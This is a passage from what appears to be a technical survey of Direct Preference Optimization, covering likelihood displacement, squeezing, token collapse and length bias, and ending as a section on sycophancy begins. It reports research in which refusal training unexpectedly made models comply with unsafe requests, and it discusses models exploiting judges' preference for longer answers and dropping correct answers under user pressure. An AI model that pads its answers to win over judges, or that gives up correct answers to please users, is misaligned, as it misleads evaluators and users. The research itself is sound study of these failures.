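leaving out some smaller factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible true reward. Since $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts complete answers, the bound says nothing useful about a language model. Even 10 prompts with 100 possible answers each would make $|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2$ equal to 100,000.

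The experiments also differed from the theory in two ways. For that small example, the theorem would require 51 models to guarantee the result with 95% probability, but the experiments used two to four. The theory also adjusts the loss for each pair according to how often that pair occurs in the data, while the experiments used one constant for all pairs. The proof is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it depends on the test results.

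Those results are encouraging. The table shows the win rate against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with Llama 3 70B as judge and each method at its best pass.

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone. With enough models in the ensemble, its win rate levelled off with further training instead of falling. Too many models made results worse for two of the base models, because each adapter then learned from fewer pairs. But all the runs used one random seed. AlpacaEval was also the only benchmark for the language models, so the experiments can't show whether PEPO prevents the losses in instruction following and mathematics that did not show up on AlpacaEval in Ivison and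 colleagues' run.

Some other methods need extra information in the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings of the answers as well as the preference between them, and proves guarantees that likewise require coverage of only one policy.

PEPO combines several models when generating text, so there is no single checkpoint to train further. Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last training step, which rules it out for recipes like those of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, where reinforcement learning follows DPO.

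## When the chosen answers also become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. With beta at 0.1, log-ratios of −5 for the chosen answer and −10 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3. But a log-ratio of −5 means the trained model gives the chosen answer less than 1% of the probability that the reference model gave it.

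In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if those other answers are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Pairs that differ in few tokens

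In 2024 Pal and colleagues suggested that displacement comes from pairs whose answers are nearly identical, and proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive to prevent it. Suppose two solutions to a sum differ in a single number. Before that number, the tokens and their contexts are the same, so the upward and downward effects on their probabilities cancel. At the number, DPO raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of the wrong one.

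The problem arises in the tokens after the number, which are the same in both answers but have slightly different contexts. DPO makes each of these tokens more likely after the right number and less likely after the wrong one. If the model's internal state is almost the same in both contexts, the two opposing gradients act on the same weights.

For example, suppose the model has only two possible next tokens and gives the one both answers share a probability of 90% after the right number and 60% after the wrong one. A small DPO step on the output weights then changes that token's log-probability by −0.06 after the right number and −0.24 after the wrong one, leaving out a common factor. The margin widens because the probability falls more after the wrong number, but it falls after the right one too. If fifty such tokens follow, their combined fall in log-probability can outweigh the gain at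 the one number that differs.

Razin and colleagues found that edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement in UltraFeedback. But UltraFeedback probably contains few pairs that differ by only a token or two, so the argument may still hold for such pairs.

### Answers that look alike to the model

Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the chosen answer less likely even with one prompt and one-token answers. They fine-tuned small models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single pair of answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over runs, fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at some point in training. The probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in the first five steps.

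A model scores each possible next token $z$ by multiplying its internal state by an output vector $W_z$ for that token. Razin and colleagues show that, for tokens outside the pair, the log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all of them. Here $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Suppose these vectors have a single coordinate that measures agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Moving from "Never" to "No" is a step of +1, which is a step towards "Yes".

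The reversal in OLMo-1B did not last. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it, which means the same as the chosen answer. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" dropped during training but was higher after 100 steps than at the start. The experiment shows that probability can move to an answer with the opposite meaning, but it does not show that the probability usually stays there.

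For longer answers, they propose a score based on the model's internal states. Let $H_c$ and $H_r$ be the sums of those states over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

The first term is large when lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. The second reflects how strongly training on the chosen answer raises that answer's own probability. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by CHES score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups.

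Length may explain part of this. Almost all the products between internal states are positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score. The comparison included edit distance and the similarity of the last internal states, but not the difference in length.

### Refusal training that made models comply

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better one.

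After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Much of the training therefore raised the probability of one refusal relative to another, while both lost probability to answers that complied. Choosing at random between two refusals gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings do not explain the effect. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs in which both answers complied.

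The dataset was narrow and had an unusually high share of pairs with similar answers. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning, where DPO has improved many models. But developers who generate pairs from a model that already refuses most unsafe requests will get many pairs with similar answers.

### Squeezing probability onto the likeliest tokens

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute the lost probability to the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores (logits) into probabilities. Lowering one token's log-probability reduces its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain the most.

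Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and training pushes down the third. One gradient step of size 1 changes their logits by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95. The new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. The top token gains about ten points, of which about four come from the rejected token and six from the middle token, even though it was not rejected.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common in off-policy pairs. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs and tracked many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. Nearly all of them lost probability during DPO. The exception was a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. Its average log-probability rose from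 −113 to −63 over eight passes.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern with code, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in vision-language models when the rejected answer is too easy to tell apart from the chosen one.

The softmax argument explains at most part of the drop. If the chosen and rejected tokens are at the same position and DPO trains only the output layer, the updates to all other logits cancel, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token can't lose probability. Squeezing can lower the chosen answer's probability only at positions after the two answers diverge, or in combination with changes deeper in the network.

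To remedy this, Ren and Sutherland run SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. Claude preferred it only 60% of the time after four passes and 54% after six. On-policy pairs should help for the same reason, since the model is already fairly likely to write both answers.

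### Why some fall is expected

A fall in the chosen answers' probability can also accompany improvement. *From r to Q* (2024) points to an identity about answers sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's is negative whenever the two models differ. If the reference gives two answers 50% each and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the average is −0.51, even if the better answer is the one that rose to 90%.

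Developers often make the reference model by running SFT on the chosen answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio should fall as DPO moves the model away from it. In a test with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fell when SFT came first, but without SFT the chosen answers' rewards stayed above zero.

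In their overoptimisation study, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the fall in the chosen answers' probability. As the fall grew, the win rate first rose and then declined. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement. That goes a little too far, because SFT doesn't make the reference model reproduce the chosen answers' distribution exactly. Prior SFT is not the only cause of displacement, since Razin and colleagues also observed it in base models.

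A fall in the probability of the chosen answers can be harmful or harmless, depending on what the model writes instead. Two models can lose the same amount of probability on these answers, but one may shift it to good paraphrases and the other to answers that comply with unsafe requests. A developer can't distinguish these cases using the log-probabilities of the training pairs, and so has to sample answers and test them.

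### Collapse onto a single token

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (October 2026) described a more extreme failure, in which a model ends up repeating one token. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank four answers to each driving prompt. On unseen prompts it ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time, yet almost every answer it wrote was the fragment "textt" repeated. Of 17 base models trained with the same loss, 14 ended up repeating one token or forms of one word.

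They trace the collapse to a shift in the model's final internal state. At position $t$, the trained model's state is

$$h_t = h_t^{\mathrm{base}} + \bar b + r_t$$

where $\bar b$ is a shift shared across positions and prompts, and $r_t$ is specific to the position. The shared part lowered the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the margin between them by less than 3 on average. The ranking loss therefore did little to stop it.

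The output layer turns the shift $\bar b$ into the same logit boost for a given token at every position. That token becomes the most likely one wherever its boost exceeds the lead that the base model's top token had over it. Li and colleagues call the ratio of the boost to this lead the dose. Adding $\bar b$ to the base model with no further training reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size didn't. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits from a collapsed model cut the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

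Unlike in squeezing, the winning token usually starts out extremely unlikely. The effect also depends heavily on the loss. The table shows results on UltraFeedback. "Demand" is the margin per token at which the gradient has fallen to about 1% of its initial weight, and the last column gives the win rate against the starting model.

| Loss and starting model | Training | Demand | Dose | Degenerate answers | Win rate |
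|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama-2-7B | Usual | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | Usual | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | Three times as long | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | Usual | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO, Llama-3-8B after SFT | Three times as long | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| Standard DPO, Llama-2-7B | Usual | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
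| Standard DPO, Llama-2-7B | Three times as long | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Standard DPO showed no sign of collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this to its low demand, which is about $5/(\beta |y|)$ per token for an answer of $|y|$ tokens, compared with about $5/\beta$ for length-normalised losses. DPO's reference model doesn't explain the difference, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse.

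By this formula, Apertus 1.5, with a beta of 25, has a demand of only 0.2. Xiaoyi Li's SimPO runs, whose settings did little to limit the updates, had a demand of about 55, including the target margin. Standard DPO with a beta of 0.01, as in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, has a demand of about 2.7 on answers of the length used here. That is close to SimPO's, so the reassuring result at a beta of 0.1 may not extend to long runs with a much smaller beta.

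### Comparing the fixes

The simplest fix adds a likelihood term for the chosen answer to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\right]$$

The extra term always pushes up the chosen answer's probability, and a large enough $\alpha$ outweighs any downward push. Pang and colleagues used this imitation term to beat standard DPO on GSM8K. It also stopped the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. But it reintroduces imitation, which can hurt when the chosen answers are worse than the model's own, as in delta learning.

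DPO-Positive applies a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\log \rho(y_c))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used weights $\lambda$ from 5 to 500. With $\lambda$ at 5 and beta at 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one still give a loss of 0.474. When the log-ratios are −5 and −10, the margin drops from 0.5 to −2 and the loss rises from 0.474 to 2.13, so the two cases no longer have the same loss.

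*Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability is close to zero, and that rejected answers still dominate training. The identity above also implies that if the reference had learned the distribution of chosen answers perfectly, keeping their average log-ratio from falling would mean not changing the model at all. A very large $\lambda$ could therefore block useful changes along with harmful ones.

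Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates more than adding the likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more. Computing the scores takes one pass of the model over the data. Few developers could discard 85% of a general dataset, but for refusal training they could get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer, which tend to have low scores.

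Li and colleagues compared several fixes under their per-token ranking loss, training Llama-2-7B for three times the usual budget. N-DPO is a length-normalised method that keeps answers' probabilities close to the reference. Li and colleagues' own recipe adds a likelihood term, removes the shared shift from part of the loss, and penalises the shift's largest effects on the logits. The middle column shows, for rejected answers, what share of the probability lost by other tokens went to a single token.

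| Fix | Share going to one token | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues' recipe | 20% | 6–12% |

Only their recipe prevented the build-up on one token, but the likelihood term alone produced the fewest degenerate answers. On UltraFeedback, the two had nearly the same win rate (65% and 64%), and standard DPO, which uses neither, did at least as well.

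Two other methods from 2026 act on the model's output layer or token probabilities. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, shift the output layer's weights slightly before computing each gradient, then apply that gradient to the original weights. Their theory follows the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda_k$, each step multiplies this gap by about

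$$1 - \eta\mu\,(\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ the squared size of the internal state and $\tilde\rho$ the strength of the shift. Pushing down a rejected answer amounts to a negative $\eta$, so the gap grows fastest where the curvature is high. A negative $\tilde\rho$ slows that growth. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the method raised the probability of chosen answers and kept the most confident answers from gaining. It costs almost nothing extra, and Luo and colleagues report gains on three models.

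*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on a generated answer, with a gate that controls when it applies. One version penalises the average of $-\log(1 - \pi_\theta)$ over that answer's tokens, which discourages the model from giving them probabilities close to 1. The method's abbreviation is DPOP, which other papers use for DPO-Positive.

Another option is to weaken the push against rejected answers, as *MaPPO* (2025) does using prior knowledge. However, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT, so weakening it too much could reduce quality.

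### What to log during a run

Most DPO programs already compute the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Developers should record the two separately, for both training and held-out pairs, and divide each by answer length. For a 200-token answer, a total log-ratio of −5 means each token is about 2.5% less likely on average, while a total of −40 means each is about 18% less likely.

It also helps to track the average probability of the model's top token and the log-probabilities of a few good answers outside the training pairs, such as paraphrases. Every few hundred steps, the developer should sample answers to a fixed set of prompts and check them for refusals, repetition and correctness. The starting model's log-probabilities for those samples can reveal nonsense that repetition counts miss. In Li and colleagues' longer SimPO run from an SFT checkpoint, no answers counted as degenerate,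 but their average negative log-probability per token under the starting model rose from 1.35 to 3.86.

| Failure | Log-probabilities | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, despite a falling chosen log-ratio | Chosen answers fall slowly, rejected ones faster | Test scores hold or improve |
| Displacement from similar pairs | Chosen answers fall most in pairs with similar answers | Meaning changes, such as fewer refusals |
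| Squeezing | Chosen answers, rejected answers and paraphrases all fall while the top token's probability rises | Less varied, with repeated phrases |
| Vocabulary collapse | One token gains at nearly every position while ranking accuracy stays high | One token or word repeated |
| Diffuse degradation | Probability spreads to many unlikely tokens | Unrelated words, with little repetition |

For runs with a high demand per token, one can also compare the final internal states with the starting model's and list the tokens that the shared shift boosts most. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that eventually came to dominate the output was among the eight most boosted before the collapse, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. They found this by looking back at finished runs, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms this check would raise.

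## Longer answers and how to limit them

Models usually write longer answers after DPO. Some of the extra text is useful and some is padding. Both can raise a model's score, because the people and models that judge answers often favour longer ones.

### A small bias in the data, a large one in the answers

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) measured the change in length on two datasets from the original DPO experiments. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, chosen answers average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2.

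The team trained Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, then sampled 256 answers from each model. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the usual range in the training data. Smaller betas gave longer answers, as one would expect if a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model lets training amplify a small bias.

### A penalty for length

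To counter this, Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the RLHF objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The steps of DPO's derivation then give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward adds $\alpha|y|$ to the usual expression, and the normalising term cancels as before. The loss becomes

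$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_c) - \beta \log \rho(y_r) + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)\big]$$

The penalty has a plus sign because, when the chosen answer is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference and leaves the model less to learn from the pair. With alpha at 0.01, if the chosen answer is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's starting gradient weight falls from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 0.40. If it is 40 tokens shorter, the weight rises to about 0.60. The average gap in the dialogue data, 3.9 tokens, lowers the weight only to 0.49. The penalty therefore works mainly by shifting weight from pairs whose chosen answer is much longer to pairs whose chosen answer is much shorter.

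The strength of the penalty depends on alpha divided by beta. With alpha at 0.01 and beta at 0.1, ten extra tokens make an answer about 2.7 times less likely than it would be without the penalty. With beta at 0.5, the same effect requires 50 extra tokens.

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the chosen answers in the datasets. At the same beta, the length penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. Among models whose answers were about equally long, penalised models with small betas had win rates nearly 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarisation than ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.5.

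Those last figures overstate the effect of the penalty alone, because beta changed too. The penalised models had moved further from the reference model, which gave them more room to improve. The experiment shows that a penalty lets a developer use a smaller beta without getting longer answers, but adding the penalty to an existing run may not raise the win rate by 20%.

The penalty also changed how the win rate developed during training. In dialogue with beta at 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked there. With a much stronger penalty, the win rate kept rising over two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues attribute the early peak to longer answers and the judge's preference for them, though Rafailov and colleagues later found overoptimisation even after correcting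 for length.

To explain why DPO lengthens answers so much, Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward. This reward had little relation to length on the datasets' answers, but on the trained models' own answers, length explained 30–46% of its variance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports 19–37% in 11 of the 12 settings with a length penalty.

Some of this correlation between length and implicit reward is unavoidable, however. When a model samples its own answers, each token adds to the implicit reward on average, because the model tends to sample tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even in a model with no bias towards length.

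### Why adding up tokens matters

In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same small change to each token's log-probability has a larger total effect on a longer answer.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in both answers. A chosen answer of 300 tokens then has a log-ratio of 3, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens has one of 2. The margin has grown although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the rejected answer were longer, the same change would shrink the margin.

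Liu and colleagues' own argument is less convincing. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities and find that the gradient is far larger for the chosen answer when it is longer, because its probability is smaller. But training changes the model's weights, and a given change in the weights moves a probability in proportion to how large that probability already is. The two effects cancel, so DPO pushes the two log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions.

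Their method, LD-DPO, discounts the tokens by which one answer exceeds the other. If the shorter answer has $\ell$ tokens, the log-probability of an answer becomes

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i \le \ell} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \tau \sum_{i > \ell} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

With $\tau$ at 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with $\tau$ at 0 the extra tokens don't count. In the example above, a $\tau$ of 0.5 lowers the chosen answer's log-ratio from 3 to 2.5, which halves the lead it gets from its extra tokens. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO deal with the same problem by averaging over tokens.

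Liu and colleagues report answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's. The table shows their results on AlpacaEval 2 for two versions of Llama 3 8B, one they fine-tuned themselves and Meta's chat model. Win rates are length-controlled.

| Training | Own SFT, tokens | Own SFT, win rate | Meta's model, tokens | Meta's model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 167 | 8.4 | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 235 | 12.6 | 393 | 40.2 |
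| Park and colleagues' penalty | 155 | 12.2 | 318 | 41.1 |
| LD-DPO | 144 | 16.8 | 308 | 44.0 |

The comparison favours LD-DPO, because the team tried ten values of $\tau$ but lists only one alpha, 0.05, for the length penalty. With beta at 0.1, that penalty is strong enough that two extra tokens make an answer 2.7 times less likely.

The best $\tau$ for the three chat models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Setting $\tau$ to 0 gave worse results, which suggests that the later parts of long answers contain some of what judges value. Applying the discount only to chosen answers cut the output length of Meta's model from 393 tokens to 352, and applying it only to rejected answers cut the length to 351.

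The second result is surprising because lowering the probability of a long rejected answer should make the model write less. One possible reason is that the discounted part includes the token that ends the answer. Ordinary DPO makes that token less likely in rejected answers, which could make the model stop later.

### How judges reward length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a model could easily exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. When they asked the GPT-4 Turbo model used as AlpacaEval 2's baseline to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%.

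Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions. It predicts the probability of a win as

$$\sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction. After fitting the regression, the program sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the predictions.

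Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, its answer is one standard deviation longer, and the last term is zero. The regression gives the model a 56% chance of winning. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the chance to 38%.

Length control narrowed the range of win rates in the GPT-4 experiment to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models with preference training fell the most places in the ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4 with much shorter answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

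The length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed.

A preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, either. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that repeating an answer three times made GPT-4 less likely to choose it, as did adding broad, unrelated details. Asking for a more comprehensive answer made it more likely. They conclude that length helps mainly by adding information. They also asked people to compare GPT-4's answers under different instructions with its ordinary ones:

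| Instruction | People | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The ordinary win rate was closer to human judgments each time. Controlling for length may still give a better ranking of different models, as the Chatbot Arena result suggests, but it also removes some credit for detail that people value.

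Reward models don't all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they rank correct solutions to GSM8K problems above incorrect ones. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and only 50% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise.

### How much of DPO's gain survives

Hu and colleagues also tested the Tülu 2 models. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, then compared each model's answer with a reference in the same range. The table gives figures before and after DPO.

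| Model | Words per answer | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate at matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6 → 8.3 | 5.8 → 9.0 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4 → 10.8 | 8.1 → 13.2 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3 → 15.7 | 10.9 → 17.9 |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain in percentage points remained at matched length. But the two tests have different starting win rates, and a point is harder to gain when the win rate is very low. DPO multiplied the odds of a win by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.6 to 1.8 at matched length. On a logarithmic scale, that leaves between half and two thirds of the original gain. Most of the improvement, as judged by GPT-4, was therefore real, though length had inflated it considerably.

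Newer DPO models don't necessarily benefit from length in this way. A tuned DPO baseline in *AdaDPO* (2026) scored 44.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without length control and 46.4% with it.

### Limiting length through the pairs

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues controlled length by filtering the preference data. Their pairs had a strong length bias because GPT-4.1, the judge, tended to prefer longer answers, and because the larger model wrote more in the pairs built without a judge. In about a fifth of the pairs of each kind, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. With Park and colleagues' penalty at an alpha of 0.01, such a pair would start with a gradient weight below 0.01, which would nearly remove it from training.

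For chat and multi-turn data, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. It didn't apply this limit to the other pairs, because longer answers helped with reasoning. It also tried several limits and chose the final checkpoint by comparing scores with answer length and by reading sample answers.

Limiting answer length lowered scores on AIME and MATH after DPO, but the team's own readers almost always preferred the shorter answers. Reinforcement learning then progressed more steadily from the length-controlled checkpoint than from one that had scored higher after DPO, and it produced a better model.

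Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during the 7-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning. That would fit the Limite 1B results, where a tight token limit hid the benefit of DPO's longer reasoning.

Preference pairs can also make answers shorter. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO moved a model towards the 15-word answers chosen in its training data. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median answer was 75 characters long, although the prompt asked for about 300.

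Balancing lengths across that dataset didn't help, and neither did using only pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters. According to the paper, this is because the colloquial style being taught also tends to be brief. Adding a small imitation term for the chosen answers raised the median length to 156 characters, but a larger one suppressed the style. Limiting length differences can therefore fail when length correlates with the quality the pairs are meant to teach.

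*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates each annotator's length bias from the labels. For annotator $k$, it adds a term $\theta_k(\delta_c - \delta_r)$ inside DPO's sigmoid, where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its partner and 0 otherwise. The term resembles Park and colleagues' penalty, but its size is learned during training. On judgements from 227 annotators, the method removed about half of the increase in answer length caused by DPO, with no loss in judged quality.

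Preference labels alone can't show how much length control is right. If every annotator favours long answers, either those answers are better or the annotators share a bias, and the labels would be the same in both cases. The developer therefore has to decide how long the answers should be.

### Padding and useful reasoning

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures padding directly, using 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for a one-line command. The study counts how many characters each model writes beyond that. Its index averages the median excess in three categories and excludes reasoning that is reported separately.

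| Model | Excess characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 269 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 531 |
| Qwen3 32B | 725 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, had the lowest excess of all 76 models. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 among 57 models and could easily be due to chance. The models also differ in many ways besides their preference training, so we can't tell from the scores how much padding comes from DPO.

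On harder questions, longer answers can reflect real ability. In *Legal Research Bench* (October 2026), models with longer answers were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Yet GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,320 words. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Much of the models' extra text was headings, background and undisputed points.

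Developers can remove much of this text with little loss of quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combines instructions to be brief, changes to the probability of stopping, and a check that the answer is complete. This cut the number of tokens by 47.6% and lowered average quality from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. Cutting answers off at the same length lowered it to 6.46.

Long reasoning needs a different test from long chat answers, because the extra tokens may be the calculation that leads to the answer, as they seem to have been for Limite 1B. When answers can be checked, a developer can compare accuracy under several token limits before deciding whether to shorten the reasoning. For chat, a developer can learn more by comparing answers of similar length and by including simple questions that need only a few words in reply.

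## Effects on agreement with users, refusals and variety

Standard benchmarks mostly grade a single answer to each question, so they can miss changes in how a model responds to an objection, which requests it refuses, and how much its answers vary. DPO can change all three, but the preference pairs often seem to affect them more than the DPO loss does.

### Dropping correct answers under pressure

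Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures one form of it in two-turn conversations. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, and the user then objects with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to have checked a textbook. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The study used 1,000 questions that all 49 of its models answered correctly at first.

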